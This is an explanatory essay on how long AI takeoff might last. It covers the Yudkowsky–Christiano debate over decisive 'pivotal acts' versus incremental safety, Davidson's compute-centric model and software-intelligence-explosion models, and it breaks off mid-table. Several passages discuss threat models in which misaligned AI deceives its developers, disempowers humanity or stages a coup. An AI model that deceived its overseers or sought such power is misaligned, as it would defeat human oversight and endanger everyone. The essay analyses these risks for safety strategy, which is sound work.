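# What AI takeoff lasting a few years implies for the choice between decisive and incremental safety strategies

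## What are decisive and incremental safety strategies, and why does takeoff speed matter to the choice?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the economy to matching, and then surpassing, humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for well over a decade about how long it will last, with guesses from minutes to more than a century. Quantitative models published between 2023 and 2025 give estimates of roughly one to ten years, with a median near three. The length matters because it bears on a dispute about safety strategy. Some researchers think safety will depend on one decisive act or one enforced halt, while others think many gradual improvements can add up to enough.

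Both camps start from the same problem. Even if one developer solves alignment, meaning that it can make a powerful AI pursue the goals its builders intend, the next developer can still build a powerful AI that is not aligned. Chips are widely available and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, so weaker and weaker actors gain abilities that only the leader had before. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, roughly estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can.) He does not derive these figures, but the argument does not need exact ones. A careful developer also cannot solve the problem by building only a weak AI. Yudkowsky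 remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Any strategy therefore needs a way to deal with the developers who come later.

### Two answers to the problem of later developers

A decisive strategy is a plan in which one act, or one enforced halt, removes the danger from all later AI developers. Yudkowsky's argument for one starts from what he calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system so capable that it kills everyone if it is misaligned. Researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a failure on this try, because nobody would survive it. Succeeding once is still not enough, because rivals are a few months or years behind. He therefore argues that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a "pivotal act", a single action that prevents anyone else from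 building a catastrophic AGI. His stock example, which he does not recommend, is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, using nanomachines that the AI has built. He considers this a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take, but he says no weak pivotal act exists, because any system able to stop every other developer is powerful enough to be dangerous. In his view, an agreement among the big actors to hold back only postpones the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. Such a halt is the other form of decisive strategy.

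An incremental strategy relies on many partial improvements in alignment, defence and governance to keep risk acceptable as AI grows stronger. Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, set one out the same month in a reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). "No particular act needs to be pivotal," he wrote, and aligned AI systems can lower the risk through ordinary useful work, including alignment research. He expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, with no single threshold, and he expects developers to keep training and correcting their systems as capability rises instead of making one leap from harmless to lethal. He agrees that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn useful things before then. They can already build toy models of alignment failure and set standards, which nobody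 can yet meet, for understanding the inside of a model. Since no single step in such a plan prevents all future developers from building dangerous AI, people have to keep improving the defences so that they hold against the most dangerous AI of each year.

The two men share more premises than this contrast suggests. Christiano also thinks that AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity for good, and that the end could look like an abrupt coup. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for a retrospective on the best posts of 2022, traces their differences to three sources, one of which is how fast takeoff will go. (The others are their attitudes to aligning AI of roughly the present kind, and their ideas of how such a debate should proceed.)

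### The traditional inference from speed to strategy

The usual reasoning considers two extreme takeoffs and draws a strategy from each.

Suppose a takeoff lasts a week and the leading project is three months ahead of the next one, which would be an unremarkable lead in most industries. By the time the second project begins its own takeoff, the first has had superintelligence, AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, for nearly three months. The first project then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others combined. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, similarly argues that if six months' lead in AI turns into centuries' lead in weapons, the country that gets there first can probably impose its will on everyone else.

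A week also gives nobody time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous one and see how alignment methods fail on them. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that all the alignment theory therefore has to be ready in advance, prepared blind and without trial and error. Governments and rival firms cannot respond in time either. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), humanity's fate in this case depends on preparations already in place, since "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Safety then depends on a single act by the leading project, whose AI gives it alone the means to stop the others before they catch up.

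In a thirty-year takeoff, the same three-month lead covers less than one per cent of the distance if progress is steady, and many actors of comparable strength advance together. AI systems cause accidents and scandals while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Engineers fix what went wrong, legislatures update the law, and the fixes carry over at least in part to the next generation. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, slow takeoff lets developers refine their safety measures by iteration and gives different actors and institutions time to coordinate. Gradual work can suffice, and it has to, because power is spread too widely for anyone to perform a pivotal act. Alexander notes the drawback that there are many opportunities to influence events but no real locus of control.

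Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the links in this reasoning separately in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Faster takeoff means less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, less time to do alignment work on systems similar to the dangerous ones, and less time for progress to spread around the world, which leaves fewer actors and makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely. He qualifies each link with "all things equal", which is reasonable because other things may well change with speed. For instance, a slower takeoff gives the world longer to suffer from AI that is merely very good. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* gives the example of mass unemployment, which has often led to unrest that would wreck long-term plans.

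The traditional inference combines two claims that people usually don't distinguish. One is about whether a decisive act is possible, which depends on the size of the leader's advantage. The other is about whether such an act is necessary, which depends on how much everyone can learn and repair during the takeoff. Conflating the two does no harm at the extremes, because a decisive act is both possible and necessary if takeoff lasts days, and neither if it lasts decades.

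### Who does the research, and with what evidence

Takeoff speed also affects what safety researchers should do now. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI control and alignment lab, wrote in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work…* (2022) that he had until recently underestimated this effect.

In a fast-takeoff world, he reasoned, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was when he was writing. Industry has no commercial reason to work on a problem that has not yet appeared, so the people who already worry about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research that ever gets done. They have only theory and weak systems to work with. As in a normal research field, they try to solve a technical problem because somebody must.

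In a slow-takeoff world, many of the same problems appear early, in AI that is commercially important but not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. Companies then work on them because their products misbehave. Most of the evidence comes from systems in use, and researchers who worry about catastrophe become a small minority of the people working on alignment. They can contribute most by guessing which parts of the problem the majority will neglect, through haste or lack of foresight, and starting on those. Shlegeris describes this as a strange collaboration across time with far more numerous colleagues who do not share one's concerns. It requires sociological predictions about what will be obvious to whom, and when, as much as technical skill.

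His example is a group of alignment proposals that includes debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their answers more easily. He had once thought that only people preoccupied with alignment would come up with these. On reflection, he expected ordinary developers to use the simple versions by default, since anyone with a capable model will use it to help check the next one. The contribution of the original work was an account of how far such methods could go.

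This argument is about incentives and has no data behind it, and its slow-takeoff half assumes that failures in weak systems resemble the failures that matter. Christiano, who is on the gradual side of the dispute, grants that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only at dangerous levels of capability. He roughly guesses that deliberate deception of the developers comes near the middle of the order in which problems appear, in which case about half of them would first appear after it. A longer takeoff gives developers more chances to look for problems, but some problems may not yet be visible when they look.

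### Where "a few years" falls on the older measures

The words "fast" and "slow" have carried all this weight without a fixed meaning. Bostrom started his clock when a machine reaches human-level intelligence and stopped it at superintelligence. He then distinguished three classes, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises: a slow takeoff needs decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one somewhere between minutes and days. Behind the classes stands a simple relation:

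$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how poorly the system responds to that effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. He expected it to rise much more steeply after a "crossover", when the AI itself would supply most of the effort. He also expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and a slow one possible. The guide questions this argument. Its weak point is that attention and money increase in many fields without any one project coming to supply most of its own inputs.

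A takeoff of a few years is moderate by Bostrom's classes if only its length counts, but Davidson and Bostrom measure different periods. Davidson's main measure runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Bostrom's starts about where Davidson's ends, and runs from human level to superintelligence. A three-year takeoff by Davidson's measure could therefore be followed by a takeoff in any of Bostrom's classes.

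Christiano proposed a different test in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 blog post. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would produce an economy unlike any in history. Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In the historical series he uses, the doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios from 2 to just under 3, and every one since then has stayed below 2. The most recent plausible ratio above 4 that he cites is from the agricultural revolution, and comes from a survey of long-run growth that Daniel Kokotajlo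 and others compiled for the research group AI Impacts. Davidson guessed that AI would produce a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, which is neither clearly fast nor clearly slow.

A three-year takeoff is a borderline case under Christiano's test. Suppose AI goes from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it in three years, and output starts to double annually straight afterwards. For the takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling must begin a year before the takeoff does. If output grows 3% in that first year, it must grow by about 25% a year for the next three, which would require firms to deploy half-finished technology very quickly. If they don't, a takeoff that looked gradual to the engineers counts as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes this possibility, in which AI has little effect on the economy until it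 is almost transformative. Conversely, even a sudden jump in capability can count as slow if regulation or a shortage of physical equipment holds back the first one-year doubling for a decade.

Yudkowsky rejects economic output as a measure of takeoff speed. In a published 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. His objection holds even without this extreme forecast, because AI could become dangerous well before it affects output figures. Measures like Davidson's, which count the years between two levels of AI capability, avoid this problem, but nobody can yet observe those levels directly.

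Few people in the dispute ever expected the slow extreme, though the shifting vocabulary has hidden this. Christiano, the usual representative of slow takeoff, thinks the passage from large impact to an unrecognisable world is "more likely to be years than decades", with a real chance of months. The traditional inference from takeoff speed to strategy is little help for a takeoff of that length. Over three years of steady progress, a three-month lead is a twelfth of the distance, and Yudkowsky's two-year lag between the leader and its followers is two-thirds. Warnings will come, but the time to act on them may run out before a legislature has finished its hearings. The two claims that went together at the extremes need not go together here. The leading project might be able to stop everyone else even though gradual defences would have been enough, or gradual defences might be inadequate even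 though no project has enough of a lead to act alone. Which of these a takeoff of a few years would bring depends on how its capabilities are spread over those years, which the label "moderate" doesn't specify.

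## How does the compute-centric model arrive at about three years from partial to full automation?

Davidson's model gives a length for takeoff and also a path that capabilities follow along the way. To get the length, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, divides a distance by a speed:

$$\text{takeoff time} \approx \frac{\text{effective compute gap}}{\text{average growth rate of effective compute}}$$

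Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Halving the calculations an algorithm needs to learn equally well therefore increases effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI for full automation than for partial automation. The speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run at any given time grows. Davidson measures both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

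Davidson's approach depends on a large assumption from Biological Anchors, Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. It assumes that researchers could have trained AI to do all cognitive work using 2020 algorithms if they had enough computing power, and that later algorithms only reduce the amount they need. Davidson's median guess for the amount needed with 2020 algorithms is $10^{36}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's individual arithmetic steps).

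### What "readily automate" means

The *Takeoff speeds report* says AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would profit from adapting their software and workflows to the AI and could do so within a year by making it a priority. AI can "readily automate" the task if developers also have enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. Neither definition requires anyone to have deployed the AI. Cognitive tasks include parts of manual jobs, such as when a plumber diagnoses a leak and chooses a repair.

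World output was roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so the starting point of 20% is worth about $10 trillion. Davidson admits the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world.

AI could in principle pass the profitability test at many tasks without matching a good human professional, because a firm may gain by replacing an employee with a program that does the job slightly worse at a tiny fraction of the cost. Even so, Davidson believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive output could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

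### The distance

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. He considers anything from one order of magnitude (a factor of 10) to eight (a factor of 100 million) plausible. He inferred the gap's size from indirect evidence because nobody had trained either of the two systems that define it.

Davidson doubted that even 300 times the effective compute of the best AI at the time, or about $10^{27}$ FLOP, would be enough to train an AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks. If training one that can perform all of them takes $10^{36}$ FLOP, the gap between 20% and 100% must be smaller than nine orders of magnitude.

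Experience with scaling suggests that going from partial to full automation takes about five orders of magnitude more compute. OpenAI used roughly 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size, which would together require 90,000 times as much compute, might take AI from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. Extrapolations of the GPT series also suggest that some language benchmarks will take about four orders of magnitude more compute to solve than others. Tasks in a whole economy vary more than those in a set of benchmarks, so the gap between easy and hard tasks should be even wider.

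Evidence from brains suggests a smaller gap. Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this, "heroically" in his own word, to a brain ten times larger, which would add about 120 points and seems enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, because it also learns from more data, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson makes a similar argument from chimpanzees in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter post about the research. Chimpanzees perhaps could not do a fifth of human tasks even with ideal training, yet humans have only about three times as many synapses, and a model three times larger takes only ten times the compute to train.

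These comparisons assume that intelligence lies on a single scale, which describes AI badly. AI systems have enormous advantages in memory, speed and practice, so they can take over some tasks long before they match people overall. Similarly, machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that are nowhere near automating the rest. The kind of training required could also widen the gap. If AI can learn a fifth of tasks from ten-second exercises but needs month-long ones for the others, the longer exercises alone add about five orders of magnitude to the training compute.

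The difficulty of automating only part of a job is a reason to narrow the gap between partial and full automation again. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and the person who does them knows the whole context. Companies usually take decades to reorganise work so that machines can do part of it, but under the definition of "readily" they have one year. An AI that can take over a fifth of a job with so little preparation may need to be almost good enough to do all of it.

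Four orders of magnitude is a compromise between these arguments. The brain comparisons deserve less weight than the scaling evidence because they don't account for how uneven AI's abilities are, so the evidence suggests the gap is more likely to be wider than this than narrower. But none of this evidence is strong. In the simplest version of the calculation, each additional order of magnitude adds about two years.

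### The speed

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities: the efficiency of AI software, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and the dollars that the developer spends. Since they multiply, their growth rates add:

$$g(\text{effective compute}) = g(\text{software}) + g(\text{FLOP per dollar}) + g(\text{dollars})$$

For software, Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model from economics, in which progress comes from research effort and each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The historical data, which he calls massively uncertain, imply that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He expects this spending to grow by 25% a year once governments and investors "wake up" to the potential of AI, which in the model happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Software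 efficiency then grows by about 31% a year, doubling every 2.2 years.

Research has a larger effect on chips, with each doubling of cumulative spending doubling price-performance about five times. But companies have already spent so much over decades that a surge in annual spending raises the total only slowly. After wake-up, FLOP per dollar therefore doubles about every three years at first and faster later.

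Davidson divides the third quantity, spending, into two parts. Global spending on AI computing doubles about every three years. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap. This share matters most in short takeoffs, because a developer can raise it quickly without waiting for new factories or better algorithms.

He puts the total at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising (his rounded components add up to slightly more) and about 0.4 afterwards. If the rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude, the other three take nearly eight years at 0.4 a year. The average over all four is about 0.5 a year. With a gap of only two orders of magnitude, the same calculation gives two or three years.

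This toy model describes a world in which developers demonstrate every new AI but never put it to work. Davidson's larger simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, treats human investment more carefully. It includes factors such as the delay between designing better chips and producing them, and the duplicated effort when more people research the same subject at once. It gives a takeoff of about 12 years without any AI labour and about five years with it.

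### How AI labour shortens the takeoff

Suppose AI automates a share $x$ of tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which then gets $1/(1-x)$ times as much human labour. AI must raise output on the automated tasks by at least the same factor, so total output also rises by at least $1/(1-x)$ times.

It can rise further, because developers can run far more AI workers than there were people doing the automated tasks. The limit depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything up. Davidson represents this with a constant elasticity of substitution function, which in simplified form combines the outputs $y_i$ of all tasks into a total $Y$:

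$$Y = \left( \int_0^1 y_i^{\,\rho}\, di \right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is negative, the scarcest tasks dominate. If AI's output grows without limit on the tasks it does, those tasks drop out of the sum, and total output reaches $1/(1-x)$ raised to the power $1 - 1/\rho$ times its old level. Davidson's best guess for $\rho$, based on evidence that he considers only weakly relevant, is −0.5. The exponent is then 3, so

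$$\frac{1}{1-x} \;\le\; \text{gain in output} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. Most of the gain comes late because the tasks still done by humans limit output until AI can do them too.

The same formula applies to research, with "research done per year" in place of output. It gives the immediate gain, which shrinks over time as the easier discoveries run out. This gain multiplies with human effort, so if companies double their own research input and AI doubles it again, the total is four times as large. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which documents a later forecast, summarises the resulting feedback loop in Davidson's model and in GATE, a similar model by the research institute Epoch AI. The amount of research done depends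 on the share of research tasks that AI has automated and on the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers. Research makes software more efficient, which increases the effective compute of the next training run, and the AI from that run automates more tasks.

Davidson also expects AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He thinks that by the time AI can readily automate 20% of all cognitive work, it will have automated at least 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, and possibly 40%. Automating 20% speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. Effective compute would then probably grow more than fivefold a year between partial and full automation, and could grow a hundredfold.

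In the full model, some tasks also require physical equipment, which no amount of cognitive labour can replace. For software research, this equipment is the computing power used in experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without any additional equipment would multiply world output by about six and hardware research by about a hundred. With these limits, AI labour shortens the takeoff about 2.5-fold, from 12 years to five.

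### From five years to a median of three

The model gives five years when every parameter takes its best-guess value. To account for uncertainty, Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a Monte Carlo analysis, which consists of 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Each simulation draws its inputs from between the conservative and aggressive ends of Davidson's ranges. Some inputs are correlated. For instance, if spending on software research grows fast, spending on hardware research usually does too. Readers can also enter their own values on the website.

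Some combinations imply that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which Davidson thought false at the time. The program discards these and draws again. This removes combinations of a low training requirement and a wide gap, because a wide gap cannot fit between the AI of 2023 and an AI that is only slightly harder to train. The median gap falls from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the median takeoff falls to about four years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortens the takeoff by another year, to about three.

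All figures below are in years and are conditional on full automation happening by 2100. For example, 10% of takeoffs are shorter than the figure in the 10% column.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks, simulations | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| All cognitive tasks, Davidson's own beliefs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| AI research tasks, simulations | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
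| AI research tasks, Davidson's own beliefs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

Davidson's own estimate has almost the same median as the simulations but a wider spread. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, mostly because capabilities might jump in a way the model cannot represent. He also expects takeoff to be about 30% longer in general, since companies need time to start using AI in research, move staff and gather data. He does not account for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution.

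The research figures are longer because the period they measure starts earlier. AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks before it can automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, and at that point it still does little to speed up its own development. Someone watching how AI companies work could therefore see a takeoff begin before it shows in what AI can do for the rest of the economy.

### How the model spreads progress over those years

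Progress accelerates steeply as full automation approaches. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time for software efficiency is 2.4 years. Two years before, it is 1.2 years, and one year before, it is only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The doubling time for chip price-performance falls from 2.7 years to 1.2 and then 0.3 at the same three points. Growth in world output also speeds up, but the model's output figures are almost certainly too high because the model leaves out the time it takes to deploy AI in the economy.

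As progress accelerates, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in software. A rival following the same path three months behind is about a fifth of a software doubling behind when two years remain, and more than one doubling behind when one year remains. A small lead that matters little in the first half of a takeoff could become a considerable advantage in the second half, when everyone has the least time to study each new generation of AI. The constant three-month lag is only an illustration, since rivals may catch up by copying or fall further behind, and the simulations do not include separate competitors.

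The model also can't predict when AI will reach the milestones that matter most for safety, such as skill at deception or persuasion, or awareness of its own situation, because it has no way to derive these from effective compute. It weights tasks by how much people are paid to do them, so it leaves out skills nobody is paid for, such as deceiving a developer. It can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion to annual output or automate 30% of research, because these depend on how many tasks AI can do and how many copies developers can run.

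Davidson fills part of this gap with his own judgement. He suspects that AI capable of giving a clear warning of danger comes after the 20% mark, and that AI capable of killing everyone if misaligned comes before the 100% mark. He expects AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it can disempower humanity. If he is right, the time between a clear warning and AI that could kill everyone is shorter than the takeoff. People would have even less time to act, because they would first need to notice the warning.

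### How the 2023 inputs have aged

Of Davidson's assumptions, the one about software progress has held up worst. He followed Biological Anchors in assuming that the efficiency of the algorithms that train general AI had historically doubled every 2.5 years. Most measurements in particular fields at the time showed faster progress, with efficiency doubling every one to two years, and he noted that a faster rate would speed up takeoff.

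*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares this with later estimates by Epoch AI. In those estimates, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, doubling in less than eight months, compared with about 1.3 times a year in the forecast. Combined with faster growth in physical computing power, this means effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, where Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold. Epoch AI likewise says models become three times cheaper to develop each year because of new training techniques and better data.

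The retrospective traces the error to Cotra's evidence. Her main source measured how quickly researchers reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount halved about every 16 months, and she assumed an even slower rate for general AI. But matching an old system is easy, researchers have already found most of the savings there, and efficiency has improved faster at the frontier. The newer estimates also have weaknesses. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most chips, a statistical comparison can attribute to the chips some of what the algorithms achieved, and if those companies use fewer chips, the error can go the other way.

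At the new growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude in just under four years without any AI labour, compared with eight years in the toy model. Applying the 2.5-fold speed-up from automation would shorten that to about a year and a half.

That is too simple, for two reasons. First, part of the present growth comes from spending that cannot keep rising at this rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These are totals for whole companies, but they resemble the growth of a little under fourfold a year that Davidson expected for the largest training run after wake-up. If developers use up this growth before AI can automate 20% of tasks, they will have less of it left for the takeoff. Second, if effective compute has grown so much faster than Davidson assumed,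 the AI systems of the mid-2020s were trained with more of it than he would have expected, but they are no more capable as a result. Each order of magnitude may therefore have added less capability than he thought, which would also make the gap between partial and full automation wider.

Limited data and duplicated research could also lengthen the takeoff. The model has no separate input for data, and good examples of skilled work may be much harder to produce in large numbers than chips. The model does include a penalty for research done in parallel, which ranks third in Davidson's analysis of the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed, after the training requirement and the effective compute gap. At the default value of 0.7, doubling the research effort at a given moment multiplies progress by $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6. If additional researchers and AI workers duplicate one another's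 efforts more than the default value implies, the feedback loop is weaker.

The way the model sets its thresholds also lets an assumption about the hardest tasks change the estimate for the early ones. If someone assumes that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson did, but keeps his figure for 20% automation, the model's code lowers the compute for 5% automation about twelvefold. Investors then start rapidly increasing their spending about two and a half years sooner, even though no one has assumed that the early tasks are easier. This mainly distorts the date of the takeoff, but it is a reason to distrust fine detail in the results.

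The training requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP is harder to check. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ in 2020, thirteen orders of magnitude less. Closing that gap would take 23 years at the growth rate Cotra and Davidson expected, and less than 13 at Epoch's rate, even without any speedup from AI. The retrospective reports that when John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, the predicted arrival of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. It also finds that Cotra's most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours to days, lies near the average of all her anchors, so dropping the others hardly changes her forecast. This makes the requirement look reasonable, but it doesn't test whether the requirement is correct.

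The requirement may well be too high, because developers can often make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when they run the trained model. Davidson cites an experiment in which OpenAI generated 100 solutions to each maths problem and picked the best, which helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought this approach could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Developers began to rely on it heavily around 2024, and according to the retrospective, the length of tasks AI could complete started to grow faster at about that time.

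A lower requirement shortens the takeoff in two ways. It leaves less room for a wide gap, and it lets AI reach 20% automation while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, a share developers can then increase quickly. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about $10^{31}$ FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. His own probabilities under this assumption are about 40% for a takeoff of less than one year, 70% for less than three and 90% for less than ten. A plan that needs three years of takeoff would therefore have about a 70% chance of running out of time.

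The median time for AI research changes much less, falling from 4.3 years to 3.7 with the lower requirement. Safety researchers and governments would therefore keep most of their time if they start work when AI begins to automate research inside AI companies. If they wait until AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, they would lose more than a third of the time they would otherwise have had.

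## What do software-explosion models predict once AI research is automated?

Davidson's 2023 measure of takeoff ends when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Several models from 2025 and 2026 start at about that point, or slightly earlier, when AI can do all AI research, and estimate how much faster progress then becomes.

An old reason to doubt that automating AI research would make progress much faster is that AI runs on chips, and manufacturing better chips takes years no matter who designs them. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) avoided this objection by asking whether AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed stock of hardware. In this scenario only software improves, by which they mean everything except the chips: algorithms, training data, adjustments made after the main training run, and the programs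 around a model that let it use tools. If progress accelerates under these conditions, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

### Why progress could feed on itself

AI systems doing research find a way to make AI software more efficient. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, which find the next improvement sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work.

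Which force is stronger depends on the returns to software research, $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ is 2, and we ignore the waste from many researchers working at once, cumulative effort must reach about 1.4 times its current level for efficiency to double again. But the last doubling also doubled the AI workforce, so the next one takes about 30% less time than the last. If $r$ is 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple while the workforce has only doubled, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If $r$ is exactly 1, the two forces cancel and software efficiency doubles at a steady rate.

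Researchers can estimate $r$ from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected several measures of software improvement, including the 16-month halving time for image recognition that Cotra relied on. The computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved every four to six months for translation and every four months for Go, though these figures come from rougher data over shorter periods. For language models, the estimate is about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, but it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The falling price of running language models suggests a halving time nearer four months, though cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for part of that fall. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of six months.

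They measure research effort by the number of people in the field and conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts $r$ above 1. This doesn't hold for all software. In a survey of algorithms of all kinds over several decades, close to half of the families barely became more efficient on large problems.

Even with $r$ above 1, a fixed stock of chips could hold the loop back by limiting how many experiments the AI researchers can run, and so could the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could shorten experiments and training runs. Others doubt that this would be enough. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI research is fully automated.

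### A model of how large the explosion would be

An $r$ above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it doesn't indicate how fast progress gets or when it stops accelerating. Davidson and Houlden addressed this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, the research organisation that published both papers. Their scenario starts with 30 AI systems replacing each researcher in an AI company. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume that the company then adds no chips and that nobody pauses to check the work for safety or legal reasons.

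The model is a version of the semi-endogenous growth model that Davidson used in 2023:

$$\dot S = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = dS$$

Here $S$ is the level of software and $\dot S$ is the rate at which it improves. Research input $R$ combines cognitive labour $L$ with the computing power $C$ available for experiments, and $\alpha$ is the weight on labour. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. The equation $L = dS$ creates a feedback loop in which better software provides more AI labour to improve software further. The constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ only set the units and the initial pace.

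With $C$ fixed, substituting the second and third equations into the first makes the growth rate of software proportional to $S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$. If $\lambda\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, software grows faster the better it gets. The ratio $\lambda\alpha/\beta$ is $r$, which is why 1 is the dividing line. The product $\lambda\alpha$ also has a meaning of its own. Written $p$ and called the parallel-labour exponent, it is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the AI workforce suddenly doubles. In these terms, each doubling time $T$ follows from the one before:

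$$T_{i+1} = T_i \times 2^{\,p\,(1/r_i \,-\, 1)}$$

So $r$ determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, and $p$ determines by how much.

If $r$ stayed above 1 permanently, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, the model sets a limit on how efficient software can become and lowers $r$ by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. An $r$ that starts above 1 must therefore fall below 1 before software reaches the limit, and progress slows from then on. The steady decline is an assumption, and Forethought says returns might instead worsen much sooner or hold up until software is close to the limit.

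### Where the four inputs come from

Because the inputs are so uncertain, the simulations draw each of them at random from a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research ($r$) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
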